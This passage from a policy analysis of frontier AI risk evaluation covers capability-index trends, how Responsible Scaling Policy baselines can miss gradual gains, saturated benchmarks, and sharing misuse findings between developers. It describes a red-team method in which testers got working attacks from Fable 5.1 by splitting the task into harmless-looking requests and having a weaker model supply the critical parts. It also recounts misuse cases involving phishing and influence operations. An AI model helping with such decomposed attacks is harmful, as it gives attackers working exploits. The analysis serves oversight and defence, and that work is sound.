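| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 160.73 | 131 | 4 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 161.98 | 245 | 17 |

The last two releases each added about 1.3 points on the index, while the uncertainty range around each score is about 10 points wide, so neither gain is significant. But scores have risen about 32 points since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in June 2024 and which Anthropic sets at 130 on the scale. That is about 25 times the gain from either of the last two releases.

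An overall score can also hide a large change in one dangerous skill. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are 1.25 points apart on the index, but Mythos 5.1 produced almost twice as many working attacks on Firefox. Developers carrying findings forward should therefore compare models on each threat model as well as overall.

If a developer treats a five-point gain as significant and each release adds four points, no model will count as significantly more capable than its predecessor. After five releases, the total gain will be 20 points, four times the gain meant to prompt a closer look.

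The off-cycle clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy limits this problem because it compares a new model with those whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analysed. In the example, the first release adds four points and needs no analysis, but the second needs one because it is eight points above the last analysed model. Small increases can't build up unnoticed for long, because the baseline stays the same until Anthropic publishes another analysis.

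The rule's weakness is that a system card counts as a public analysis, and Anthropic publishes one with each release. If each card analyses the relevant risks, the point of comparison moves forward every time, and each model is again compared with its predecessor. An analysis can also reuse the previous one's reasoning. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold for automated research for the same reasons it had given for Mythos 5.

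Risk Reports provide some protection against missing gradual changes, since Anthropic has to assess the absolute level of risk in each one. The threshold for automated research also uses a longer baseline, comparing the current pace of progress with the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations. Cybersecurity gets neither protection under the policy, because the Risk Reports have no cyber threat model. Gradual changes are probably easiest to miss in cybersecurity, which also has the most evidence of real misuse.

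Tests that have become too easy make the total even harder to see. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of its attempts on Firefox, so the next model can improve by at most two percentage points, however much better it is at hacking. Anthropic has dropped one cyber benchmark because its models had mastered it. It also no longer runs many of its older automated tests of AI research, after recent models beat the best human results. Each dropped test leaves one less way to compare new models with earlier ones.

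The simplest remedy is to keep a fixed reference point. Anthropic does this in one respect, by comparing new models with a trend line fitted to releases before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reported "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. Mythos 5.1 lies above the old line by about as much as other recent Mythos-class models, so Anthropic concluded that the leap was a one-time gain and had not permanently sped up progress. Comparing Mythos 5.1 only with Mythos 5 would not have shown the leap.

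The model that people misused is a natural reference point for comparing later models. Anthropic could give Sonnet 4 and each new model the bird flu researcher's tasks and report the total change since the case. It preserves the weights of retired models, so it could do this even after customers lose access. When it revised its test of cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1, it ran the new version on Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which shows that repeating tests on older models is practical.

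### Sharing findings between developers

A developer's own records contain only part of many operations, because the people running them use several companies' models. In October 2025 OpenAI described a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to help with phishing and malware, and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. The Russian-origin influence operation that returned to ChatGPT used it to write instructions for making videos, apparently with other companies' models.

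Public reports can connect evidence held by different companies. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation that OpenAI then linked to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI credited Anthropic's timely and detailed reporting with making the connection possible. Neither company could have seen from its own records that the actor had moved between them.

A refusal by one model can also send an operation elsewhere. In early 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's safeguards had worked, but another developer would have learned more from the request than from the refusal.

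Tests of a single model have the same blind spot. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours trying to get it to reproduce known attacks. Fable 5.1 alone never produced a complete one. In four sessions the testers got a working attack, but only by splitting the task into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical parts. The finding is not alarming, because Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well unaided. It still suggests that developers should test their models in combination, as real attackers use them.

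Developers already share technical indicators such as web addresses and account details. These help another company find the same group quickly, but the group can change them within days. Descriptions of methods stay useful for longer, and every developer could use tests based on them. Companies would need a common vocabulary to share these descriptions and tests efficiently. Anthropic describes attacks with MITRE's catalogue, while OpenAI sorted some of its 2025 cases into AI-specific categories such as "LLM-Assisted Post-Compromise Activity". Anthropic is talking to MITRE about adding autonomous behaviour to the catalogue, which could give both companies one set of terms.

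Agreements between companies can't cover models that people run on their own computers. The Chinese user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports that described the use of locally run models, especially Chinese ones, and no developer could have cut off access to those. Shared tests would help a little, because anyone can run them on an open-weight model to find out how far it could advance an operation that other companies have already seen.
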